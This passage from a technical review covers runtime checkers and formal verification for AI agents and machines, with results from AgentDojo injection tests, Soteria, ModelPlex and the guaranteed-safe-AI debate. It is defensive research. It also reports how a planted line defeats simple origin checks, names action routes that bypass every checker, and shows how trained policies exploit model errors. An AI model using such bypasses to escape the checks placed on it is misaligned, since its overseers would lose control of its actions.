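The effect on ordinary work depends heavily on the rule. Palumbo and colleagues tested two sets of origin rules on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. The first set, from an earlier system, FIDES, forbids consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Their own set checks each action and its arguments. It can permit a call after the agent has read untrusted text, provided the user asked for that effect and the target comes from an acceptable source.

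They ran GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times each. In the results below, every agent also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a defence. An attack counts as successful only if it had an effect:

| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
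| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with its own origin rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

FORGE's own rules stopped about as many attacks as the FIDES rules and allowed nearly twice as much ordinary work. They also stopped most of the attacks that got past the simple list of tools, but completion of ordinary tasks was 11 percentage points lower than with the list. The few attacks that still succeeded affected only the agent's written reply to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

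### When the record lacks the history

Checking temporal rules requires a record of approvals, times and other relevant events. Kekatos and colleagues examined how much of this information existing benchmarks contain. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal logic, without running any agents. Their five general rules each require earlier approval, consent or confirmation, and cover deleting data, removing protections, making payments, sending data, and changing devices or settings.

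STAC, one of the benchmarks, contains 483 chains of tool calls that end in a harmful step. MonPoly flagged that step in 347 of them, or 71.8%. Two independent monitors, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347, so an error in MonPoly probably doesn't explain the results.

On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the ordinary runs. The banking tasks were the most extreme case, with 97.4% of attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs flagged. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so every payment broke the rule requiring earlier approval. A list of forbidden verbs would have given the same verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

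A flag must also come early enough to prevent harm. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule was broken before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% at that call. In the remaining 29.9%, the rules flagged nothing. These figures come from fixed recordings, and a live agent might have changed course after a refusal.

More specific rules, such as rules about where a payee's details came from, separated attacks from ordinary runs better. But they rely on content that an attacker may be able to influence. One planted line defeated a simple origin check in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. A stricter version, which ties each value to the lookup that produced it, resisted this attack and flagged no more ordinary runs than the simple check did.

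### Verifying a plan before the first call

A checker that judges one call at a time may block an agent only after the agent has made changes that leave no permitted way to finish. To avoid this, He and colleagues' system, Soteria, has a language model write a plan, which Dafny verifies before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a graph in which each edge is a tool call or a decision, with a condition on the results so far.

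In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels the reservation if at most 24 hours have passed. Dafny follows every path through the plan and keeps a log of calls for each function. At the end of a path, every entry in the cancellation log must have an earlier match in the `No-Flown` log. On the cancelling path the `No-Flown` log is empty, so Dafny rejects the plan, and the model receives the reason and tries again. Dafny also confirms that every call meets the tool's stated requirements and that the plan cannot get stuck. This plan cannot get stuck because the number of hours is always either at most 24 or more than 24.

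Plans can also include steps that must happen later, such as reading a file back after writing it. Blocking individual calls cannot enforce this requirement, because the agent violates it by skipping the read. Dafny can confirm that every path through the plan includes the read.

The model has a limited number of attempts at a plan, eight in the main tests. If none passes completely, the agent uses the best partly verified plan. The agent may also depart from its plan, so the runtime checker tests every call, even when the plan has passed.

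He and colleagues tested four models on the airline and retail tasks and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files and other tools. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The last three columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | No checker, rule-breaking runs included | No checker | Best other checker | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
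| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

No agent using Soteria broke a rule in any of the tests. This is expected, because He and colleagues scored the runs against the same formulas that the checker enforces. They also corrected some of these formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The gains in completed tasks are harder to interpret. On the retail tasks, Opus without a checker often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the user to a human. The plan specified which change to make, so much of this improvement comes from planning. The models also ran at low reasoning effort. Palumbo and colleagues report 88.4% for the older Opus 4.5 on the same retail tasks without a checker, far above the 53.5% here, although their set-up differed in other ways too.

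He and colleagues also added the components one at a time on the airline tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed 44% of them without a violation when it followed an unverified plan. Verifying the plan raised this to 46%, adding a library of ready-made partial plans to 50%, and adding the runtime checker to 60%. In a separate test with five runs and only three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For this model, verifying the plan added less than checking each call. Planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent makes a new plan each time the user replies. On the Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan each, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

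### From a written policy to formal rules

Companies write their policies for people, and the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench run to hundreds of lines. Someone has to translate these into formulas, and language models now often write the first draft. The fixed checker enforces whatever the formulas require, so any translation error becomes part of the trusted base.

Measured error rates for such translations are scarce. Dantas and colleagues cite one benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues add that such translations usually have valid syntax, so a parser will not detect the errors. These percentages cannot be carried over to rules about tool calls, which may be easier or harder to translate than planning problems.

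One of Soteria's published formulas shows what an error could look like. In an example plan, insurance entitles a passenger to cancel only for health or weather reasons, but the printed formula for this rule requires only that the passenger has insurance. A checker that used this formula would let an insured passenger cancel after a change of mind, and the run would count as free of violations.

He and colleagues had a language model draft the formulas, then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. Palumbo and colleagues review their translations in both directions, confirming that every relevant requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. They also search for rules that contradict or duplicate one another. A rule that covers the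 right subject but lacks one condition could still pass a quick two-way review.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, add a solver to the review. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, records of ordinary tasks and failures under attack. The rules refer to a fixed set of fields with a limited number of values, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. For each security requirement, the solver searches for field values r and a decision v that satisfy

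Rules(r, v) and not Requirement(r, v).

For example, one requirement might be that untrusted content must never trigger a message to an outside address. If the draft rules allow such a message, the solver returns a case where this happens, and the model revises the rules. If the solver shows that the rules meet every requirement, administrators review the rules and approve them for use.

The solver therefore checks every combination of field values, but only against the requirements that somebody wrote down. It cannot detect any others in the company's policy. A language model also has to fill in some fields while the agent runs. The final decision follows fixed rules, but it can still be wrong if the model misjudges where an argument came from.

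People also make mistakes in formal rules, as the baggage check of Reddy and colleagues shows. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tool calls into categories by keyword. One keyword for approvals, "ack", also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, and some read-only functions counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Replaying ordinary tasks helps find rules that are too strict, because each false block appears in the log. Rules that are too lenient are harder to find, because a forbidden call that passes looks like a permitted call in the log.

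### How many actions reach the checker

FORGE's guarantee, like Moon and Varshney's theorem, assumes that every relevant action passes through the checker, because even a correct rule has no effect on an action that never reaches it. The guarantee also assumes that the recorded facts are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly exclude actions outside the points where FORGE is connected.

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 kinds of route by which an agent's decision can take effect, and work out which of them a checker covers in each of several positions. A gateway between the agent and its remote tools covers one of the 15, or three if the operators also send local tool traffic through it. Five kinds bypass every checker they considered outside the operating system's kernel. A checker in the kernel could observe up to 14, depending on how its developers connect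 it.

Kernel records cover more than a gateway does but contain less information. A gateway receives the full text of a tool call, so it can check the amount of a payment or the recipient of an email. Kernel records show that a program opened a file or a connection, but not the content that passed through it, so they are of little use for rules about the meaning of a call.

Most of these figures come from analysing the designs. Experiments confirmed the predictions for the four routes tested, out of 15. The figures also count kinds of route rather than actions, so a checker on one route may fully cover an agent that uses only that route. To measure coverage for a particular agent, Toyoda and colleagues run a fixed set of actions and compare the checker's log with the kernel's. They then classify each action as checked, missed or prevented by another mechanism. Operators can repeat this test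 whenever they change the agent's tools or how it connects to them.

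## The model and measurements the checker relies on

A correctly programmed test can still accept a harmful action if it uses a wrong description of the machine or a wrong sensor reading. Suppose the checker assumes the cart can brake at 5 m/s², but its worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s². From 10 m/s the cart then needs 100/8 = 12.5 m to stop, not 10 m. At 16 m from the wall, the network proposes to hold that speed for the next half second, covering 5 m. The decision module accepts because it calculates that the cart needs 15 m in total, when it actually needs 17.5 m. Half a second later the cart is 11 m from the wall. The backup brakes as hard as it can, but the cart hits the wall at 3.5 m/s.

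A bad measurement has the same effect. If the brakes work but the sensor reads 16 m when the true distance is 14 m, the checker passes the same command and the cart hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. In both cases, the checker's code and its soundness proof are correct, but the proof's assumptions about the cart are false.

### Testing the model while the machine runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for detecting mismatches between a model and the real machine. Engineers first model the controller and the physics together, and use a theorem prover to prove that every run of the model is safe. ModelPlex then derives a test from this model to check whether the model could have produced the real machine's latest control cycle.

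Their running example is a water tank with a maximum level m. The controller measures the level x and chooses a flow f, which is positive when water enters. It runs again after at most ε seconds. The theorem prover replaces the differential equation for the level with its solution, leaving conditions that a small program can evaluate:

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε
- x⁺ = x + ft and x⁺ ≥ 0

x⁺ is the level after t seconds. The first condition concerns the controller's choice, so a program can test it before the valves move. The other two concern the physics and need a second measurement. Every step of the derivation is formally proved, so a cycle that passes all three tests fits the model, and the original proof applies to it.

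Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.8 litres and ε is half a second. The controller may let in at most 0.4 litres per second, and after half a second at that rate the level should be 10 litres. A reading of 9.9 fails the test. The tank is in no danger of overflowing, but it may have a leak, and the proof assumes there is no leak.

ModelPlex monitors come with a proof of their correctness, and they check both the controller's commands and the system's physical behavior against the model. When a check fails, the system switches to a verified fallback. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this arrangement with Simplex.

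The switch may come too late. In the first cycle, the cart with worn brakes holds its speed and moves exactly as the model predicts, so it passes the test. In the second cycle, the backup commands full braking. The model predicts a speed of 7.5 m/s at the end of the cycle, but the cart is moving at 8 m/s, so it fails the test. By then it is 6.5 m from the wall and needs 8 m to stop. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety after a mismatch only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without such a limit, the monitor can still detect deviations when the sensors take readings, but not between readings.

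Sensor noise is another difficulty, because real readings almost never satisfy an equation such as x⁺ = x + ft exactly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state. Any allowance for noise hides small faults. If each speed reading can be off by 0.2 m/s, the measured change in speed can be off by 0.4 m/s. Brakes that deliver 4.2 m/s² instead of 5 reduce the speed by 0.4 m/s less than expected in one cycle, so the test cannot distinguish them from good brakes until it compares readings over a longer period.

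### Learning inside a verified model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines these monitors with reinforcement learning. If the last cycle fits the model, the policy chooses among the actions that the proof covers. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

Fulton and Platzer lift the restrictions when the model turns out to be inaccurate. They reason that the restrictions are no longer justified once the model that produced them is wrong. ModelPlex would start a fallback instead. Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem covers only environments that the model describes accurately, so it gives no guarantee for the unrestricted actions.

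They tested the method on simulated cruise control, where a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. The policy could accelerate, brake or keep its relative speed. In a second version, a disturbance moved the cars 2 units closer together with 5% probability. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states:

| Training | Crashes | Loses the leading car | Follows steadily |
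|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbances, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbances, without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented almost all crashes, but even with them the policy followed steadily from fewer than 4% of the starting states. The policy trained without monitors crashed from more than 80% of the starting states, so it is a weak baseline. According to the paper's text, the monitors reduced the number of states from which the car fell behind, but its table shows more than five times as many with the monitors as without.

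In a final experiment, the policy earned a reward for returning to behaviour that the model describes. When disturbances occurred with 50% probability, the number of crashing states fell from 41 to 34. At 5%, it fell from 3 to 2, which could easily be chance.

### Several models and safety margins

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a program that starts with several candidate models. The policy may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each cycle, the program deletes the candidates that the observations contradict. If one candidate is accurate, the program never deletes it, so every action the policy takes is safe under that model.

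For example, the cart's maximum braking could be 4 m/s² in one candidate model and 5 m/s² in the other. When the cart is 16 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the weaker candidate requires it to brake at 1.12 m/s² or harder. Both candidates predict the same result for braking at 1.12 m/s², so the program needs harder braking to tell them apart. After one cycle of full braking, the speed will be 8 m/s if the weaker candidate is right and 7.5 m/s if the stronger one is. If it is 7.5 m/s, the program deletes the weaker candidate, and the cart can approach the wall faster from then on. One version of the algorithm favours actions that rule out candidates.

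In another cruise-control simulation, every acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor that stayed constant within each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the 2018 method caused 204 crashes and the new method caused none. If the cart's brakes overheated after the program had deleted the weaker candidate model, no accurate model would remain and the theorem would no longer apply. For a car that first crosses a junction and then meets a pedestrian, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of candidates between the two tasks.

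Engineers can also keep a single model and add a margin for everything they are unsure of. Suppose the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², the distance reading is accurate to 0.3 m and the speed reading to 0.2 m/s. The decision module then uses the worst value of each:

(v + 0.2)T + aT²/2 + (v + 0.2 + aT)²/(2 × 4) ≤ d − 0.3.

With readings of 16 m and 10 m/s, the cart now has to brake at 1.8 m/s² or harder, whereas the original test let it accelerate at up to 0.87 m/s². If the brakes and sensors are in fact perfect, the checker falsely blocks every command between these two values.

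A learned model needs a similar margin. If its prediction of the next state is never off by more than e, the decision module can accept an action when every state within e of the prediction is recoverable. Establishing e is the hard part. The largest error in 10,000 recorded cycles does not bound the error in all states, and errors measured under one policy may not apply to another that drives the machine into different states. A bound that holds everywhere needs a further assumption, such as a known Lipschitz constant for the error.

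Fulton and Platzer can also build a linear model from recorded data, together with a controller and a proof that the controller is safe under the model. This automates the proof, but people must still judge whether the data represent the conditions the machine will meet.

### When a policy finds the model's errors

Training can turn a rare error into a frequent one. Suppose a checker accepts 10,000 plans, ten of them wrongly, and those ten are the fastest. A policy that picks an accepted plan at random will choose a wrongly accepted one once in 1,000 attempts on average, but a policy that always picks the fastest will choose one every time. An error rate measured on random plans is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate for a policy trained to choose fast plans.

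The policy can exploit the error without any information about it. If the policy is rewarded for speed, training pushes it towards the highest acceleration the decision module accepts, which is 0.87 m/s² when the cart is 16 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. At that limit, the cart hits the wall at 1.5 m/s if its brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5. A slower policy that braked at 2 m/s² could still stop with brakes that deliver only 4 m/s². If the policy trains in a simulator that uses the same wrong braking figure, the cart never crashes there, so the policy is rewarded for behaviour that fails on the real cart.

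A compliance monitor can reveal the error only after the machine has deviated from the model. Margins help if they cover the worst error, not just the average one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues add in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that powerful AI systems are themselves likely to create unprecedented situations. Their designers should assume that conditions after deployment will differ from those in testing.

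### Rules about pedestrians

A margin can cover a distance sensor's error because that error is a number with a limit. But the rule "brake if a pedestrian is within stopping distance" requires a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, normally a neural network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the checker receives an empty list, applies the rule correctly, and allows the car to keep driving.

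Engineers cannot close this gap by verifying the detector, because images of pedestrians are as hard to define mathematically as images of aircraft. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes research on safety specifications for vision systems in particular domains. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) groups shields, Fulton and Platzer's method, and Neural Simplex together as formally constrained reinforcement learning. All three start from quantities that something else has already measured. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 paper explicitly assumes that the agent observes the whole state directly.

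One partial remedy is to use multiple models of how an obstacle might move. A robot can allow for the obstacle standing still, moving in a straight line or weaving, and keep clear of it in all three cases. This helps when the robot has detected the obstacle but cannot predict its movement, though not when the robot has missed the obstacle.

Redundant detectors reduce the number of misses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² cases, or once in a million for n = 1,000. But heavy rain can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. If each detector fails once in 1,000 cases, and the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both fail once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

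Designers can also choose a rule that doesn't mention pedestrians, such as stopping for any solid object in the vehicle's path. The laboratory rover of Nesti and colleagues used such a rule, based only on distance. A car that followed one would also stop for an empty cardboard box.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this way of working to advanced AI, including systems more intelligent than people. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

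- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It can set a limit on risk, and the term covers more than the safety properties of formal methods.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification under the world model.

The developers may use a set W of world models if they are unsure which one is right. A simple version of the guarantee is then

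P_w(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε for every w in W,

where ε is the accepted risk. Ideally, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, society should decide on acceptable risks through collective deliberation. They also require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. The evidence can be a formal proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches a bound as the computation continues. The last of these is much weaker than a proof, because the estimate may still be wrong when someone has to act on it.

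Dalrymple and colleagues propose this because they consider testing insufficient for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer can hide a backdoor in a network so well that finding it without the trigger is as hard as breaking a cryptographic code. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are good evidence only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present state of AI with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

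### Objections and replies

Critics of the proposal accept that formal verification works for software but doubt that it can give strong guarantees about the physical world. They argue that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Despite huge investment in self-driving cars, their models of the road are still rough approximations. Defenders reply that a model can be sound without being exact. It might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, just as the cart's model can specify that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s². This answers the objection wherever engineers know such a limit and the machine can still be useful within it. But a sound model of how a conversation affects a listener might have to allow almost any outcome, and a checker that relied on it would block nearly everything.

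Critics also object that nobody could measure the starting conditions for an accurate simulation, such as the complete state of a human body. Defenders answer that ranges for the starting conditions are enough to bound the outcome. But ranges tend to widen as predictions extend further ahead, as the reachability analysis of the cart showed. Defenders therefore suggest verifying a system for a short period and shutting it down afterward unless a new verification succeeds. This works better for a power grid than for an action whose harm may appear years later.

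Critics and defenders disagree most concretely about machines that synthesise DNA. Critics argue that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years, while the most advanced simulations recently covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Defenders would check only whether any protein the sequence encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. They concede that this would also block some useful gene therapies. This check is far more feasible, but it rules out only one route to harm, and critics point out that there are others.

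The runtime monitoring in the proposal would still be useful alongside a real guarantee, contrary to another objection. In ModelPlex, for example, the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor tests whether the model still holds.

Defenders of the approach concede that it doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify formally. They recommend it for electricity grids, supply chains and critical software. Critics ask what share of economically valuable work such tasks make up, and the defenders' reply gives no estimate. The share matters for the proposal's ambitions because a developer could verify a grid controller and still sell an unverified general assistant.

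Defenders and critics also disagree about whether AI can do the modelling. Defenders point to AI systems that already write programs and formal proofs. Critics accept the progress in proofs but see little sign that AI can supply the missing models of biology or human behaviour. In work by Cao and colleagues, language models found many certificates, which supports the defenders, but they were given the equations of each system as part of the problem, which supports the critics.

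Critics ask how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Defenders suggest cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering, but that hardware must then be trusted too. The critics' most direct complaint is that nobody has built a convincing demonstration.

### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set out to provide one through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which has run since 2024. ARIA originally planned to use frontier AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

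ARIA has changed most of this plan. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it stopped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

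In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from this work to an open-source toolkit for formal models and proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects may finish. Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he is now an adviser.

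By late 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. One of the remaining physical projects is about medicine supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply processes, and is working with companies to build and test applications. ARIA does not yet list any physical system that operates under a quantitative guarantee, so the critics still do not have the demonstration they requested. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

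ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to the objections to world models. Still, those objections are weakest for software, because a program's instructions have exact definitions. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software on a helicopter withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. She notes that the effort of writing proofs used to grow steeply with system size, and hopes AI will change this.

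The revised thesis keeps physical systems as a later goal and runtime monitoring as an additional defence. Among the problems that need further work, it lists how a buyer can know that a proof belongs to a particular system. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects the trusted base to consist increasingly of specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

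## Properties that no check of single actions can enforce

Some rules concern more than a single action, so a checker that judges each action separately can miss violations even when its sensors are accurate and its model and test are correct. A checker can enforce some of these rules by keeping a record of earlier actions. For others, there are proofs that no checker of a given kind can work.

### Harm that accumulates over permitted steps

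Suppose a user lets an assistant transfer up to €1,000 a day to any one recipient. As with the tenant's budget, a limit on each single transfer would not enforce this. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a daily cap like this as an example and enforces it with one counter for each combination of recipient and day. Before a transfer of v euros, the checker tests

spent(recipient, day) + v ≤ 1,000,

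and it adds v to the counter only if the transfer goes through. After three transfers of €300 to the same person, a fourth fails because 900 + 300 = 1,200. A new day brings new counters, so the checker never has to reset one. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own dates could start a new day whenever it reached the cap.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call it a compositional authorization failure when every action passes its own check but the actions together break the user's policy. They gave a calendar task to an agent built on the language model Qwen3-30B. The user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure, and without a guard the agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 runs, a difference that could be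 due to chance. With a guard that added up what the agent had already disclosed, it never exceeded the limit, and this guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. An agent built on another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

The checker's record has to track whatever determines the harm. A cap per recipient does not stop the assistant from sending €1,000 to each of 50 people. A second counter for the day's total would prevent this, but only if somebody thinks to add it.

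### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

A daily cap of €1,000 is a safety property because the violation is complete as soon as the total passes the cap. Formally, let P be the set of traces that comply with a rule.

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation in P.

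"The agent sends nothing after reading a private file" is a safety property. "The agent eventually answers the customer" is a liveness property, because an answer may still come no matter how long the customer has waited. Many rules, such as "pay the rent eventually and never pay a stranger", combine the two.

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and can only stop it. The argument of Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, rests on three limits of such a monitor:

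- It observes only the present run, so the rule must judge each run separately.
- It has no information about the future. If the run breaks the rule now but might comply later, the monitor must stop it anyway, since the program might end before it complies.
- It must reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps.

A rule that fits these limits is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. For the rule about private files, the monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It stops the program if the program tries to send a message in the second state.

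One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has received payment for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except provide the service. But the program can still do nothing, and stopping it would not help the customer.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties by stopping the program. The rule "no user waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected after a finite time, such as eleven seconds. But time keeps passing after the program stops, so the user can still wait longer than ten seconds. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the limit, though the user still doesn't get the printer.

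*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The cart's checker, for example, can prevent an acceleration command but cannot prevent the cart from rolling on.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more properties if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own.

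One example is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. A program that hasn't yet performed the audit can still do so later, so a monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce this rule. An edit automaton can enforce it by storing each action and reporting to the program that the action succeeded. When the program performs the audit, the automaton releases all the stored actions. If the program never performs the audit, no action takes effect, which also complies with the rule. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

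This method works for what Ligatti and his co-authors call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it. The automaton can safely release the stored actions whenever the run so far, including those actions, satisfies the property. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

Other liveness properties have no such moments. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It opens files 1 and 2, closes 1, reopens 1, closes 2, reopens 2, and continues like this forever. The program complies, because every time it opens a file, it later closes it. But at least one file is always open after the start, so the automaton would hold the program back forever.

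The method also requires that the program can continue as if the stored action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails for email, because a monitor cannot wait for the reply to a message before deciding whether to send it. Agents that use tools constantly depend on such replies. For example, an agent that books a flight needs the airline's response before it can choose a hotel.

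### Irreversible actions

Ray examines a checker, called a gate, that must decide on each irreversible action before it takes effect. A gate is transparent if it never blocks or changes an action in a compliant trace. Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent only if the rule it enforces is a safety property.

Suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then there is an infinite trace x that breaks the rule, although every finite beginning of x has a compliant continuation. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of x one at a time. At step n, the gate has the same history and proposed action as on some compliant trace that starts with the same n actions, so a transparent gate must allow the action. This is true at every step, so the gate allows all of x, which breaks the rule, and the gate is therefore not sound.

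Conversely, a gate can enforce a safety property by refusing every action that would make a violation unavoidable, as long as it can recognise these actions from its records. Ray shows that the limit still holds if the gate makes random decisions or substitutes a different action.

Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has two options:

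- If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate cannot take the money back.
- If it blocks the payment, it may be blocking an agent that would have confirmed in the next step.

An edit automaton could enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Irreversibility removes that possibility.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the tool or the rule. If the bank can reserve money and release it later, the first step is reversible and the gate can postpone its decision. If the customer can confirm before the payment, the rule becomes "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property. However, a confirmation that the payment has arrived can only come after the payment. The shields that make a delivery robot return to its charger can enforce liveness because they have a model of the robot's surroundings and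 can steer its choices as well as refuse them.

### Rules that compare runs

A hyperproperty is a condition on a whole set of runs rather than on each run separately. For example, Ligatti and colleagues mention a policy that the cryptographic keys used across all runs must be evenly distributed over the possible keys. No single run can break this policy, because one key alone cannot be evenly or unevenly distributed.

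Often, no check of single actions can enforce confidentiality. Schneider explains that whether information flows from x to y in a run depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The times it offers may depend on which slots are free, but must not depend on why the others are busy.

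Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free, and the assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting but slot 11 when that same slot contains a confidential job interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice between them depends on the interview, so a colleague who notices the pattern can work out what the user is hiding.

The rule compares two traces t and t′:

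if low(t) = low(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′).

Here low(t) is the request and other inputs that need no protection, D(t) is the context the assistant may use (the free and busy times), and α(t) is the part of its message that matters to the policy, such as the slots it offers. Two finite traces are enough to prove a violation, so computer scientists call this a 2-safety property.

A monitor that examines single runs and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule. For any trace t, an assistant that produces only t complies, because t can only be compared with itself, and α(t) = α(t). An alarm on t would therefore be a false alarm. Since t could be any trace, the monitor never raises an alarm, even on two traces that together prove a violation.

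The proof holds however the monitor works and however much of the run it records, so using a more capable language model as the monitor would not help. The proof does assume that the monitor must never raise a false alarm. A monitor that blocks every message after the assistant has read the reasons for busy slots would prevent the leak, but it would raise a false alarm whenever an assistant read the reasons and ignored them.

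### Comparing two runs in practice

An auditor can test the assistant by changing "interview" to "team meeting" in a copy of the calendar and running the same request again. If the assistant is deterministic and its offers differ, it has broken the rule. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two offers can differ by chance without revealing anything. The auditor then has to run the request many times with each calendar and compare the results statistically. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty for every possible agent.

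They also had nine language models judge examples of this leak. Each model judged ten scenarios three times, first one action at a time and then with both runs side by side. For comparison, it judged harmless cases in which both runs offered the same slot, and cases in which the assistant openly forwarded data to an outsider. The table shows in how many of the 30 trials each model objected:

| Judge | Leak, one action at a time | Harmless case | Open violation | Leak, both runs together |
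|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
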